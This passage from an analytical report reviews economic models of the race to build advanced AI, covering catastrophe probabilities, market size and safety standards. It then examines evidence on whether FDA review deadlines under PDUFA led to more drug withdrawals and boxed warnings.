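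In a case called "Subversion", the leading state pauses and the one behind races. Suppose the winner takes everything and the leader would win 88% of the time if both behaved alike. In the model, Subversion then occurs if a disaster is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. The leader can pause because it will probably win anyway, while the follower has little chance unless it races. This is another version of the one-sided standard, except that the leader adopts it willingly and accepts that it may lose.

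### How large the effect might be

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between three companies during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. In the model, when the companies race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If a rule held all three to the same share, set to maximise their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

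Gan asks how much safer another month of delay would have to make things before a company accepted it. The measure is cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk added up over the period. Under the common rule, a month is worth waiting if it lowers this total by 0.0025. A racing company requires about 0.083, which has three parts:

- 0.0025 comes from ordinary impatience, since profits are worth more sooner.
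- 0.005 arises because the company counts only a third of the danger that its speed creates for all three.
- 0.075 comes from the contest, because a company that arrives later is less likely to win the commercial prize.

The contest's share of the added risk depends on the order in which Gan removes the parts, because they multiply one another. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%. If each company instead counted all the danger from its own research but still competed for the prize, the chance would fall to 33%. The contest therefore accounts for 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule if it is removed first, and 39% if it is removed second. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, those shares are 69% and 20%.

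None of these figures is a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing companies put half of their computing power into research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that share. The contest's large part in the 0.083 is therefore mostly a result of how the model was set up. The comparison between rules for one company and rules for all is more informative, though it uses the same inputs.

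If one company alone slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That is about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves. Whether rivals slow down at all in response to a small restraint depends on the size of the prize and the number of companies. With two companies, Gan's condition for slowing down always holds. Similarly, the follower in the reviewer illustration raises its safety from 0.2 to 0.6 when the leader has to meet a minimum of 0.8. The common assumption that a rival will carry on at full speed therefore doesn't follow from these models.

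Gan also finds a weakness in shared standards that the 2016 model can't represent. In Gan's model, requiring every company to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%, because the companies take computing power from their customers and race faster. Gan concludes that the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary promise by six companies to adopt safety controls and audits, won't slow the race. A pre-release review has the same limitation if developers can continue their research during it.

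### More companies, more speed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how market structure affects the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In the model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more firms, more goes into speed and the risk rises. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article by the public-policy school UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may as well try to win.

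Gan finds a similar pattern. When two companies race, they put 11% of their computing power into research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With three companies, the figures are 50% and 75%, and with four they are 95% and 81%.

Limiting each firm's resources doesn't necessarily make the race safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources always bring AGI sooner, but that the effect on risk reverses at the critical market size. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because some of them go into safety. According to UChicago Harris, they also find that if one firm can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down too. Firms may therefore sincerely want regulation that covers everyone while refusing to slow down alone.

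### What the models take for granted

All of these models assume that safety work slows development. In the 2016 model, each unit of safety cancels a unit of capability. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) concludes that competing states push safety down to the lowest workable level, but only if work on alignment slows the growth of capabilities. Some safety work also improves the product, so a company has no competitive reason to cut it. How much time a review adds has to be measured.

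The bleakest results also depend on one winner taking most of the prize. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a game that is close to winner-takes-all and finds that racing is the only rational strategy even when everyone might die. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume that exactly one country develops AGI. If the loser could copy the winner within months, as DeepSeek did with OpenAI's reasoning method, *e* would be lower and the pressure on safety would be weaker. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that an American race with China could become a race to the bottom on safety, but also note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

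The hardest assumption to defend is that states act like firms. Fudenberg and Koh, Gan, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues all model companies, and Fudenberg and Koh say only that their results might apply to the United States and China. Abraham and colleagues do model countries, but they assume that governments guide their companies' choices and can always speed up development by moving resources away from reducing risk. The American government, which tests AI models by agreement with their makers, has much less control. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a party facing an election every four years may not do what is best for its country in the long run.

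Treating a country as one team also leaves out that a national review holds all the companies it covers to the same minimum standard but doesn't bind their rivals abroad. Whether American review makes the race safer or causes the country to lose its lead depends on which of these effects matters more, and we can't determine that from a model with only two teams.

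## Drug approval deadlines, withdrawals and boxed warnings

The models in the previous section assume that less safety work means more danger. Testing that assumption requires evidence on whether reviewers miss more when they are short of time, and the FDA has the longest record. It has reviewed new drugs under deadlines since 1992, and researchers have argued for years over whether the drugs it approves just before a deadline are more dangerous than the others. The deadlines came from a bargain between Congress, the agency and interest groups, but the record can still help show how time pressure from any source affects a review.

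### The bargain of 1992

The FDA had no time limit for reviewing new drugs before PDUFA. Its critics complained more about how long it took to approve drugs than about the ones it rejected. The agency now works to deadlines in return for industry fees, which pay for reviewers.

The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, according to Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012). The fees would cover about half of the $680 million that the agency would spend on reviewing new drugs in 2008, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The act therefore gave reviewers more colleagues as well as less time, so its overall effect can't be attributed to deadlines alone.

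The FDA's goal for how quickly to review a drug depends on whether the drug is classed as priority or standard. Priority drugs treat a condition with no satisfactory alternative or improve significantly on existing products, and the FDA aims to decide on them within six months. The goals tightened in steps, which the Institute of Medicine's *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007) lists by the fiscal year in which a company applied.

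| Year of application | Standard drugs | Priority drugs |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 55% within 12 months | Same as standard |
| 1995 | 70% within 12 months | Same as standard |
| 1996 | 80% within 12 months | Same as standard |
| 1997–1998 | 90% within 12 months | 90% within 6 months |
| 1999 | 90% within 12 months, 30% within 10 | 90% within 6 months |
| 2000 | 90% within 12 months, 50% within 10 | 90% within 6 months |
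| 2001 | 90% within 12 months, 70% within 10 | 90% within 6 months |
| 2002 | 90% within 10 months | 90% within 6 months |

The goal is to "review and act on" an application, and a refusal meets it just as an approval does. A company that is refused can answer the objections and apply again, which starts another review cycle with its own deadline. The deadline can also be extended by three months if the company submits a major amendment, such as a new safety study, according to a later FDA statement of the goals. A reviewer who is running out of time therefore has ways to avoid approving a drug that isn't ready.

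Carpenter and colleagues write that an agency that misses the goal still faces embarrassment, pressure from Congress and the possible loss of tens of millions of dollars in fees that pay for staff. Psychiatric Times likewise describes the deadlines as backed by a threat of funding cuts. Once a deadline has passed, the drug can no longer count towards the year's 90%, so the agency has much less reason to hurry. A bad approval harms the agency's reputation, but the harm may take years to appear, if anyone notices the mistake at all. Managers therefore have a strong reason to meet the deadline.

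### Decisions pile up before the deadline

Carpenter and colleagues tested whether review deadlines affect FDA reviewers, using 1,034 new molecular entities (drugs with an active ingredient that the agency had not approved before) approved between 1950 and 2008. If deadlines had no effect, approvals would show no particular pattern around the sixth, tenth or twelfth month of review.

They estimated the hazard of approval in each month, which is the chance that the FDA approves a drug in that month if it hasn't already. The hazard is more useful than a simple count of approvals because fewer drugs remain under review as time passes. They adjusted the hazard for the size of the agency's staff, the year of application and the company applying. The figures below are multiples of a baseline hazard, so a figure of 2 means approval was twice as likely as in a baseline month.

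| Type of drug and deadline | Two months before the deadline month | Deadline month | Two months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority, 6 months | 2.1 | 17.5 | 1.5 |
| Standard, 12 months | 0.4 | 11.7 | 1.5 |
| Standard, 10 months | 0 | 7.8 | 3.8 |

Before PDUFA there was no such peak, and priority drugs were less likely to be approved in the sixth month than in the fourth or the eighth. When the standard deadline moved from twelve months to ten, the peak moved with it, so coincidence is a poor explanation. The rise in the tenth month is statistically significant compared with the tenth month under the old deadline, but the fall after the ten-month deadline isn't significant.

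The estimates rise again about three months after each deadline, to 9.7 for priority drugs, 6.4 under the ten-month clock and 4.5 under the twelve-month clock. A major amendment extends the deadline by three months, so some reviewers were probably still working to a deadline at that point. But the drug safety studies put drugs approved then in the comparison group, which would make any harm from haste look smaller than it is.

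Bunching of approvals near the deadline is only weak evidence of carelessness. A reviewer might settle every safety question by the fourth month but wait to sign until the sixth, when the decision is due. Finding out whether the deadline affects the quality of review requires tracking the drugs after approval.

### The 2008 study and its correction

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, by Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn (*New England Journal of Medicine*, March 2008), compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before its deadlines with drugs it approved at other times. Of the deadline drugs, 14% were later withdrawn from the market because of harm found after approval or given a boxed warning, the strongest warning that the FDA requires on a label, compared with 3% of the others.

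The cardiologist Steven Nissen called the study a "wake-up call", but the FDA rejected it. Janet Woodcock, who ran drug evaluation, said that the "FDA won't approve a drug if we're not ready", according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The agency also said its own database of approval times differed from Carpenter's. This objection is serious because an error of a few weeks in an approval date can move a drug from one group to the other.

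In July the journal published a letter from Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, together with Carpenter's reply. Carpenter admitted omitting "four or five" boxed warnings but said that the FDA had missed many as well. He put his raw data and a 151-page memo online. KFF Health News reported the corrected figures as 15% of 88 deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others.

After the correction, the deadline drugs had about three times the risk, down from nearly five times. Chance would still not easily produce a gap that large. The corrected percentages correspond to about 13 and 11 drugs, and a standard calculation from those counts gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4 to 6.5 for the ratio.

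### The FDA's own table

The FDA published figures for 314 new drugs submitted between 1993 and 2004 and followed to the end of 2007. It counted a drug as a deadline approval if it approved the drug in the first review cycle and in the last two months before the review deadline. This also produced groups of 88 and 226. The ratios and intervals below are calculated from the agency's counts.

| Outcome | Deadline approvals | All others | Ratio of rates | Approximate 95% interval | FDA's p-value |
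|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety withdrawal | 5 of 88 (5.7%) | 6 of 226 (2.7%) | 2.1 | 0.7 to 6.8 | 0.19 |
| New boxed warning | 10 of 88 (11.4%) | 19 of 226 (8.4%) | 1.4 | 0.7 to 2.8 | 0.395 |

A p-value of 0.19 means that if timing made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 19 times in 100. Researchers usually want less than 5 in 100 before calling a result statistically significant. This result doesn't meet that standard, but the table doesn't show that deadlines are harmless either.

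There were only 11 withdrawals. If timing made no difference, about three of them would be expected among the 88 deadline drugs, but there were five, so the apparent doubling comes from two drugs. Two more withdrawals in that group, seven instead of five, would have lowered the p-value to about 0.03. If deadline approval really did double the risk of withdrawal, from 2.7% to 5.3%, a study of this size would find a significant difference only about one time in four. Both intervals include 1 (no difference) and 2 (a doubling), so the data are consistent with either.

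The FDA also listed the drugs by name, which shows where its count differed from Carpenter's. The five deadline approvals that left the market were the painkillers Bextra and Vioxx, the cholesterol drug Baycol, the diabetes drug Rezulin and the antibiotic Raxar. Bextra and Rezulin had also received boxed warnings. Counting each drug once, 13 of the 88 deadline drugs (15%) had a withdrawal or a boxed warning, the same rate as Carpenter's corrected figure. Of the 226 other drugs, 23 (10%) did, compared with 5% in Carpenter's figures, a difference of about a dozen drugs. On the FDA's count, the rate for deadline drugs was about 1.5 times the rate for the others, with an interval from about 0.8 to 2.7.

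Some entries are debatable. Trovan, an antibiotic, appears twice among the deadline drugs because it came in two chemical forms, although the FDA received both applications on the same day and later added both warnings on the same day. Elidel counts as an ordinary approval because it took 11.9 months, and the FDA defined the deadline window as months nine and ten. But its maker applied in December 2000, when the agency still had a 12-month goal for 90% of standard drugs, and the approval came two days before that deadline. Moving only Elidel to the deadline group would be unfair, because any drugs with the same timing and no warning would have to move too.

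Boxed warnings are also a rough measure of how well reviewers assessed a drug. The diabetes drugs Avandia and Actos got new boxed warnings on the same day in August 2007, and the antidepressants Celexa and Cymbalta got theirs on the same day in February 2005. A warning that covers several similar drugs is weak evidence of whether the reviewers of any one of them ran out of time. Because some warnings were shared in this way, the 29 warnings are also fewer than 29 independent pieces of evidence.

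The choice of comparison group is the more important problem. Every deadline approval in the table came in the first review cycle, whereas many of the 226 others did not. Of these others, four of the six withdrawn drugs and 16 of the 19 drugs with new warnings had needed two or three cycles. The FDA had turned these drugs back at least once, which suggests that many were difficult cases.

Among first-cycle approvals, the deadline drugs had five withdrawals and ten new warnings, while the other drugs had two withdrawals and three new warnings. The table doesn't give the number of first-cycle approvals among the 226 other drugs, so we can't compute the rates. New warnings would have been equally common in both groups only if about 26 of the 226 were first-cycle approvals. If 100 were, the deadline drugs had nearly four times the rate of new warnings. The FDA's table therefore looks reassuring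 largely because it includes drugs that the agency had previously refused to approve.

That doesn't prove Carpenter right, because leaving out the difficult drugs may bias the comparison in the other direction. Many first-cycle approvals outside the deadline window were probably easy cases that the agency finished early.

### A larger sample and more controls

The 2012 paper by Carpenter and colleagues tries to account for such differences between drugs. It follows 337 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2007 and uses logistic regression, which estimates how one factor changes the odds of an outcome while holding others fixed. The model includes the year of application, whether the drug had priority status, how many drugs already treated the same disease and how many approvals the company had already won. It also includes a separate term for each of 137 diseases, which helps because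 a cancer drug and a sleeping pill carry different risks and go to different reviewing divisions.

The results below compare drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The odds of an event are the number of cases in which it happened divided by the number in which it didn't. For rare events, an odds ratio is close to the ratio of the rates. The intervals are calculated from the coefficients and standard errors in the paper.

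| Outcome | Odds ratio | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Safety withdrawal | 6.92 | 1.5 to 32 |
| New boxed warning | 3.27 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Discontinued dosage form | 1.54 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The deadline drugs also received about 1.7 times as many safety alerts, in a smaller sample of 247 drugs approved since 1996. The figure for dosage forms isn't significant. It is also the least relevant, since a company may stop selling a particular tablet just because few people buy it.

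The odds ratio of 6.92 is very imprecise. Its interval includes both a 50% increase in the odds and a more than thirtyfold increase. The model has a term for each of 137 diseases, with an average of two or three drugs per disease, and hardly any of those drugs left the market. The FDA's withdrawal counts give an unadjusted odds ratio of only 2.2. It is reasonable to conclude that the deadline drugs did worse, but not that they were seven times as dangerous.

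Carpenter and colleagues also matched deadline drugs with others that had similar recorded characteristics, then repeated the comparison. Under one of their two matching methods, they discarded drugs with no good match. Matching makes the result depend less on the form of the equation. The paper reports some variation between specifications, with many significant positive links and no significant negative ones. However, matching can't adjust for factors that weren't recorded, possibly including the number of patients who took each drug. The main analysis does not include usage, and a rare side effect is more likely to be discovered if a drug has millions of users.

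Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that the paper had left out "obvious confounding variables", factors that could affect both the timing of an approval and the safety of the drug. They also found several clear errors in its data. When they corrected the data and added their own variables, the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli had written the FDA's letter about the 2008 study, so each side was defending a position it had already taken. A handful of withdrawals can decide the result, so the disagreement isn't surprising.

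Evidence from people outside the original argument is therefore more useful. Healio (2017) reported that Downing and colleagues followed a later group of drugs for a median of 11.7 years. Approvals near the deadline made up 23.6% of the sample. The study counted 123 safety events: three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 other safety communications. After adjustment for other characteristics, these events were 1.9 times as frequent among the near-deadline approvals, with a 95% interval from 1.19 to 3.05.

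This is better evidence of a link than the FDA's table, because the sample had several times as many events. The estimate is also more moderate than the 2012 one. But nearly all the events were warnings or communications, and three withdrawals are too few to support conclusions about the most serious failures. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (2026), a literature review, still describes Carpenter's finding as suggesting only "a potential link" between deadlines and the quality of decisions.

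### Haste or harder drugs

Even if drugs approved just before their review deadlines have more safety problems, the deadlines may not be the cause. One explanation is that reviewers who run short of time check less, consult fewer people and write worse labels. The other is that difficult drugs take longer to review. A drug with an ambiguous side effect in its trials will use most of the available time, while a straightforward one may be ready early. The difficult drug would be more likely to cause problems later even if the reviewer had unlimited time.

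An invented example shows how large the second effect could be. Suppose 5 of 100 easy drugs and 15 of 100 hard drugs will turn out to have a serious problem, however much review they get. Reviewers finish reviewing 80 of the easy drugs and 20 of the hard ones early, and the rest near the deadline.

| | Easy drugs | Hard drugs | Later problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved early | 80 | 20 | 4 + 3 = 7% |
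| Approved near the deadline | 20 | 80 | 1 + 12 = 13% |

The drugs approved near the deadline have almost twice as many problems, even though nobody rushed their review. This kind of sorting could in principle account for the entire ratio of 1.9 that Downing and colleagues found.

There is some evidence of sorting. In the same study, drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many safety events as the others (a ratio of 0.46). If speed itself were dangerous, one would expect the opposite. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* describes a more recent study of 560 drugs, in which the time to the first safety action was about a sixth as long after reviews of more than 400 days, other things being equal. Those reviews ran well past the ordinary deadline, so haste to meet it is an unlikely cause. It is more plausible that these were troublesome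 drugs and the FDA could tell.

But the same 2017 study makes it harder to attribute the whole link to long reviews, because its estimate for near-deadline approval already adjusts for whether the review lasted less than 200 days. That adjustment is crude, since drugs whose reviews all took more than 200 days can still differ greatly in difficulty. If the FDA approves a priority drug just before its six-month deadline, the ratios for near-deadline approval (1.9) and a short review (0.46) roughly cancel out, giving about 0.87. Compared with drugs approved at other times, the model therefore suggests that such a drug is about as risky as one with a longer review, but riskier than one with an equally short review.

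Carpenter and colleagues also compared deadline drugs with drugs that the FDA had approved after a similar time before PDUFA. They report that this supported their main result. The test is sensible because the earlier reviewers had no deadline to meet. However, the FDA was generally slower then, so a drug approved in 12 months in the 1980s may have been easier to review than one that took the full 12 months allowed under PDUFA.

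A more direct way to look for haste is to check which steps reviewers skipped. In the last part of a review, the FDA consults its advisory committees of outside experts and settles the wording of the label. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried that they had too little time for both, and the report described a "rush to finalize drug labels at the end of the process". Carpenter and colleagues examined drugs approved between 1986 and 2006 and found that those under the deadline system were significantly less likely to have gone before a committee than those without deadlines. Drugs approved in the deadline window also seemed less likely to have gone before a committee than drugs approved at other times, but this difference was significant in only one of two models.

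The committee finding fits the haste explanation better than the hard-case one, because the FDA would probably seek more outside advice about difficult drugs. It also suggests why the damage might show up in boxed warnings. Committees usually discuss labels. In a sample of 26 meetings about new drugs in 2008, they did so every time, and only twice briefly. Without that discussion, a risk visible in the trial data may not get a prominent warning until after the drug is on sale. But nobody has shown that the drugs that went without a committee were the ones that later caused trouble, so the mechanism remains a plausible guess.

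Calendar dates offer another way to test the effect of deadlines, because they have little to do with how difficult a drug is to review. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that approvals surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.64% of approvals came in December, compared with about 8.3% if they were spread evenly over the year. Drugs approved in these surges were associated with significantly more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, particularly the drugs that regulators had rushed most.

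Cohen and colleagues call this "desk-clearing", meaning that regulators want to finish a certain amount of work before a break and examine the last few files less carefully. No law sets these deadlines, and no agency loses fees for missing them. If a holiday can lower the quality of a review, a deadline tied to fees could plausibly do so too. The study also covers several agencies with different rules, so its results are less likely to be due to something specific to the FDA.

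Some sorting may still occur, because regulators choose which applications to clear. They would probably clear the easy ones first, which would make the December drugs look safer and cause the estimate to understate the effect of haste. But a regulator might also use the end of the year to clear a difficult application that had been pending for months, which would have the opposite effect.

In the United States, some PDUFA deadlines fall in December, partly because companies also submit many applications that month. The FDA's list includes several applications that arrived on 30 December, among them the two for Trovan, which the agency approved the following December, just before the 12-month deadline. The application for the painkiller Celebrex arrived on 30 June 1998, and the agency approved it on 31 December, at its six-month deadline. A study of December approvals and a study of deadline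 approvals will therefore sometimes count the same drug. The surges in approvals before different countries' holidays are harder to explain by PDUFA deadlines.

These studies make it likely that haste causes some of the extra problems, but they don't show how much. Harder drugs do tend to be approved closer to the deadline, and the available controls for difficulty are weak. Haste and difficulty may also work together. An extra month of review helps little with an easy drug but may help a great deal with one that has a puzzling safety signal, so a deadline would do most of its harm among the drugs that would have taken the full review time anyway. To separate the two explanations properly, an agency would have to randomly assign deadlines of different lengths to similar drugs, which the FDA has never done.

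All of these comparisons are between drugs approved under similar rules, so they would miss any harm that PDUFA did to every review equally and any benefit from the reviewers its fees paid for. They also leave out applications that the FDA refused, although a reviewer rushing to meet a deadline may refuse a good drug as well as approve a bad one.

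## Whether faster drug approval did more harm than good

PDUFA gave the FDA deadlines and extra reviewers at the same time, so judging the law as a whole means comparing drugs from before and after 1992. In *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts (PDUFA)*, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues found that approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002. They attribute about two-thirds of the fall to PDUFA, mostly in its first five years.

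Some of that speed came from having more staff. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 applications and found that reviews got 3.3 months shorter for every 100 staff the FDA added. According to GAO's *Food And Drug Administration* (2002), a report by Congress's auditor, the number of staff reviewing drugs rose from about 1,300 to 2,300. The 3.3-month figure can't hold over that whole range, because 1,000 extra staff would have saved 33 months, more than the total approval time in 1991. Still, the finding suggests that a review can become shorter without becoming less thorough.

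The extra drug reviewers led to cuts in the FDA's other work. PDUFA obliged the agency to protect its own spending on drug review, and Congress did not fund pay rises, so the agency cut about 1,000 posts in areas such as food safety and medical devices. It also inspected device makers less often. A study of drugs would not detect any resulting harm.

### Withdrawals hardly changed

GAO found that companies withdrew for safety reasons six of the 193 new drugs approved in the eight years before PDUFA took effect (3.1%) and nine of the 259 approved in the eight years after (3.5%). The later rate is 1.1 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 3.1, so the data are consistent with the risk of withdrawal having halved or tripled.

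Shorter periods look more alarming. The counts below follow from GAO's percentages and totals.

| Year of approval | New drugs | Withdrawn for safety | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–1988 | 91 | 4 | 4.4% |
| 1989–1992 | 102 | 2 | 2.0% |
| 1993–1996 | 128 | 2 | 1.6% |
| 1997–2000 | 131 | 7 | 5.3% |

GAO highlighted the rise in drug withdrawals after 1996, and the FDA replied that there were too few withdrawals to support the comparison. The FDA's objection was reasonable, because the rise was from two drugs to seven, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six.

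The tighter deadlines of the late 1990s are also an unlikely cause. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) lists the withdrawn drugs with their dates. The FDA approved five of them in 1997, but their makers had all applied between December 1994 and November 1996, before the agency began moving its standard deadline from 12 months to 10.

GAO's count predates the 2004 withdrawal of the painkiller Vioxx, which the FDA approved in 1999. Including it would raise the later rate to 3.9%. In *Industry funding of the FDA* (2005), Berndt's team accounted for the unequal follow-up by comparing drugs at the same age, using only those that had been on sale long enough. They found no significant difference between the two eras (p = 0.39), though Philipson and colleagues concede that with so few withdrawals the test would probably miss a real difference.

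Canada provides a partial comparison, since it introduced industry fees in 1994. Lexchin (2014), in *How safe are new drugs?*, found that companies withdrew 22 of 528 drugs approved there between 1990 and 2009, and that the rate was between 3.9% and 4.4% in every five-year period. But half of the withdrawals came about three and a half years or more after approval, and Lexchin had followed the newest drugs for less than four years, so the rate for the last period may rise.

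Whether a drug is withdrawn also depends on the available alternatives. The diabetes drug Rezulin stayed on sale despite deaths from liver failure until the FDA had approved safer alternatives. The antibiotic Raxar left the market after relatively few reports of harm, because doctors had plenty of substitutes. A stable withdrawal rate is therefore weak evidence that the quality of review stayed the same.

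### More warnings and more reported reactions

In *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings*, Frank, Himmelstein and colleagues (2014) counted boxed warnings as well as withdrawals and followed drugs for longer. Up to 16 years after approval, 26.7 of every 100 drugs from the PDUFA era had received a new boxed warning or been withdrawn, compared with 21.2 of every 100 earlier drugs.

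The longer follow-up matters because half of all boxed warnings came after a drug had been on sale for 12 years, so a study that stops after five years will miss most of them. The Hospitalist reports that 114 of the 748 drugs in the study received boxed warnings and only 32 were withdrawn, so the figure that combines warnings and withdrawals mostly measures warnings. A critic in Forbes objected to combining them.

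Changes in warning practice are a more serious problem. A drug approved in 1980 reached its sixteenth year in 1996, while one approved in 1995 reached it in 2011. Between those dates the FDA went through the Vioxx scandal, and in 2007 Congress gave it the power to order label changes. The FDA had become readier to warn by the time the later drugs reached that age, so some of the increase from 21 to 27 may have nothing to do with the original reviews.

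Frank and colleagues acknowledge that they could not establish causality. Public Citizen, a consumer group whose staff helped write the study, issued a press release, *Safety Concerns About New Drugs Revealed* (2014), in which Frank says that the FDA "is apparently failing to distinguish useful drugs from toxic ones". The data don't support this much stronger claim.

In *The risk we bear*, the economist Mary Olson (2008) avoided some of these difficulties by comparing each drug's own review time with the number of serious reactions that doctors and patients reported. *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary by AHRQ, the US health research agency that helped fund the work, gives the results for 310 drugs approved between 1990 and 2001. A review 10 months shorter was associated with 12% more serious reactions and 11% more deaths in a drug's first two years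 on sale. The average drug had about 57 reported deaths in that period, so the increase amounts to about six more. Once Olson controlled for review speed, PDUFA itself made little difference, which suggests that any harm it did came through faster reviews.

Yet Grabowski and Wang, in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, used similar reports for drugs introduced between 1992 and 2002 and found no link between the reports and review time. Both studies account for how widely people used a drug, how novel it was and whether other countries had it first, so none of these factors alone explains the disagreement. The dates may explain it, because Olson's sample includes drugs approved in 1990 and 1991, when reviews were very slow, and Grabowski and Wang's does not. Including those years gives Olson a bigger contrast between slow and fast reviews, but it also reintroduces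 some of the problems with comparing eras.

The results are less contradictory than they look. If faster review raised every kind of harm by 12%, GAO's withdrawal rate would have risen from 3.1% to about 3.5%, which is what GAO found. The match is probably luck, but it shows how a real but modest increase in harm could go unnoticed in a count of withdrawals.

### Life-years gained and lost

None of these studies counts the patients who got a useful drug sooner. Philipson and colleagues tried to, in a calculation that they published in a journal in 2008. It has four steps:

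1. They used 662 drugs to estimate how much later each would have been approved without PDUFA.
2. They took the sales of 284 drugs, moved them later by that delay, and worked out how much value the delay would have destroyed.
3. They divided the value between companies and patients. Companies gained about $11 billion after costs and fees. Patients gained $7 billion if companies captured all of a drug's value until its patent expired, and $19 billion under more generous assumptions.
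4. They divided the total, $18 billion to $31 billion, by $100,000 per year of life. The result is 180,000 to 310,000 life-years.

To estimate the losses, Philipson and colleagues used nine drugs that companies had submitted under PDUFA and later withdrawn. The FDA had received reports of 3,252 deaths among people taking them. The researchers converted these deaths into about 56,000 lost life-years and called this an extreme upper bound, because they assumed that without PDUFA the FDA would never have approved any of the nine, that the drugs helped nobody, and that everyone who died would otherwise have lived as long as an average person of the same age and sex.

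The main objection is that the life-years gained were converted from sales, not observed, so a baldness pill that brought forward $100 million of value would count as 1,000 life-years. Olson (2013), in *Eliminating the U.S. drug lag*, adds that insurance distorts the sales figures, since an insured patient may take a drug that is worth less to them than its price. The gains also include company profits. The table shows how much these choices matter.

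| Value of a life-year | Gains, companies and patients | Gains, patients only |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 180,000 to 310,000 | 70,000 to 190,000 |
| $300,000 | 60,000 to 103,000 | 23,000 to 63,000 |

Philipson and colleagues discounted the gains to their 1992 value but did not discount the losses of 56,000. Discounting the losses in the same way lowers them to about 44,000, which is still more than the lowest estimate for patients alone.

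The "upper bound" on losses isn't really one either, because it leaves out about 16,000 hospitalisations, any harm from drugs that stayed on the market and every unreported death. In 2005 the FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The reports that Philipson and colleagues used contain fewer than 10,000 deaths and hospitalisations for Vioxx. If only a quarter of the deaths from the nine drugs were reported, the losses would roughly equal the lower estimate of 180,000. However, some patients in the reports would have died anyway.

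Olson's 2008 estimate allows a separate rough check. If PDUFA shortened approval by six or seven months, her figures imply about 7% more deaths, or perhaps 1,000 extra reported deaths among the drugs in her sample that the FDA approved after the law passed. At Philipson and colleagues' average of 17 years lost per death, that is about 17,000 life-years. This estimate covers all new drugs, but only their first two years on sale. The measured harm from faster approval is therefore fairly small, and PDUFA probably did more good than harm, but any estimate of how much good it did is close to guesswork.

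### Approval on less evidence

The FDA can also approve drugs sooner by asking for less evidence. Accelerated approval, which began in 1992, lets a company rely on a surrogate, a measurement likely to predict a benefit to patients. For example, a cancer drug may be approved because it shrinks tumours, before anyone knows whether it helps people live longer. The company then has to confirm the benefit.

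Special routes of this kind have become normal. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024) found that the share of new drugs using at least one expedited route or special designation rose from 49% before PDUFA to 74% between 2012 and 2022.

*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) followed all 52 new cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020. By April 2025 the FDA had taken safety action on 36 of them (69%), typically about two years after approval. Most of these actions added to the ordinary warnings on the label. Six drugs received new boxed warnings, and two left the market for safety reasons.

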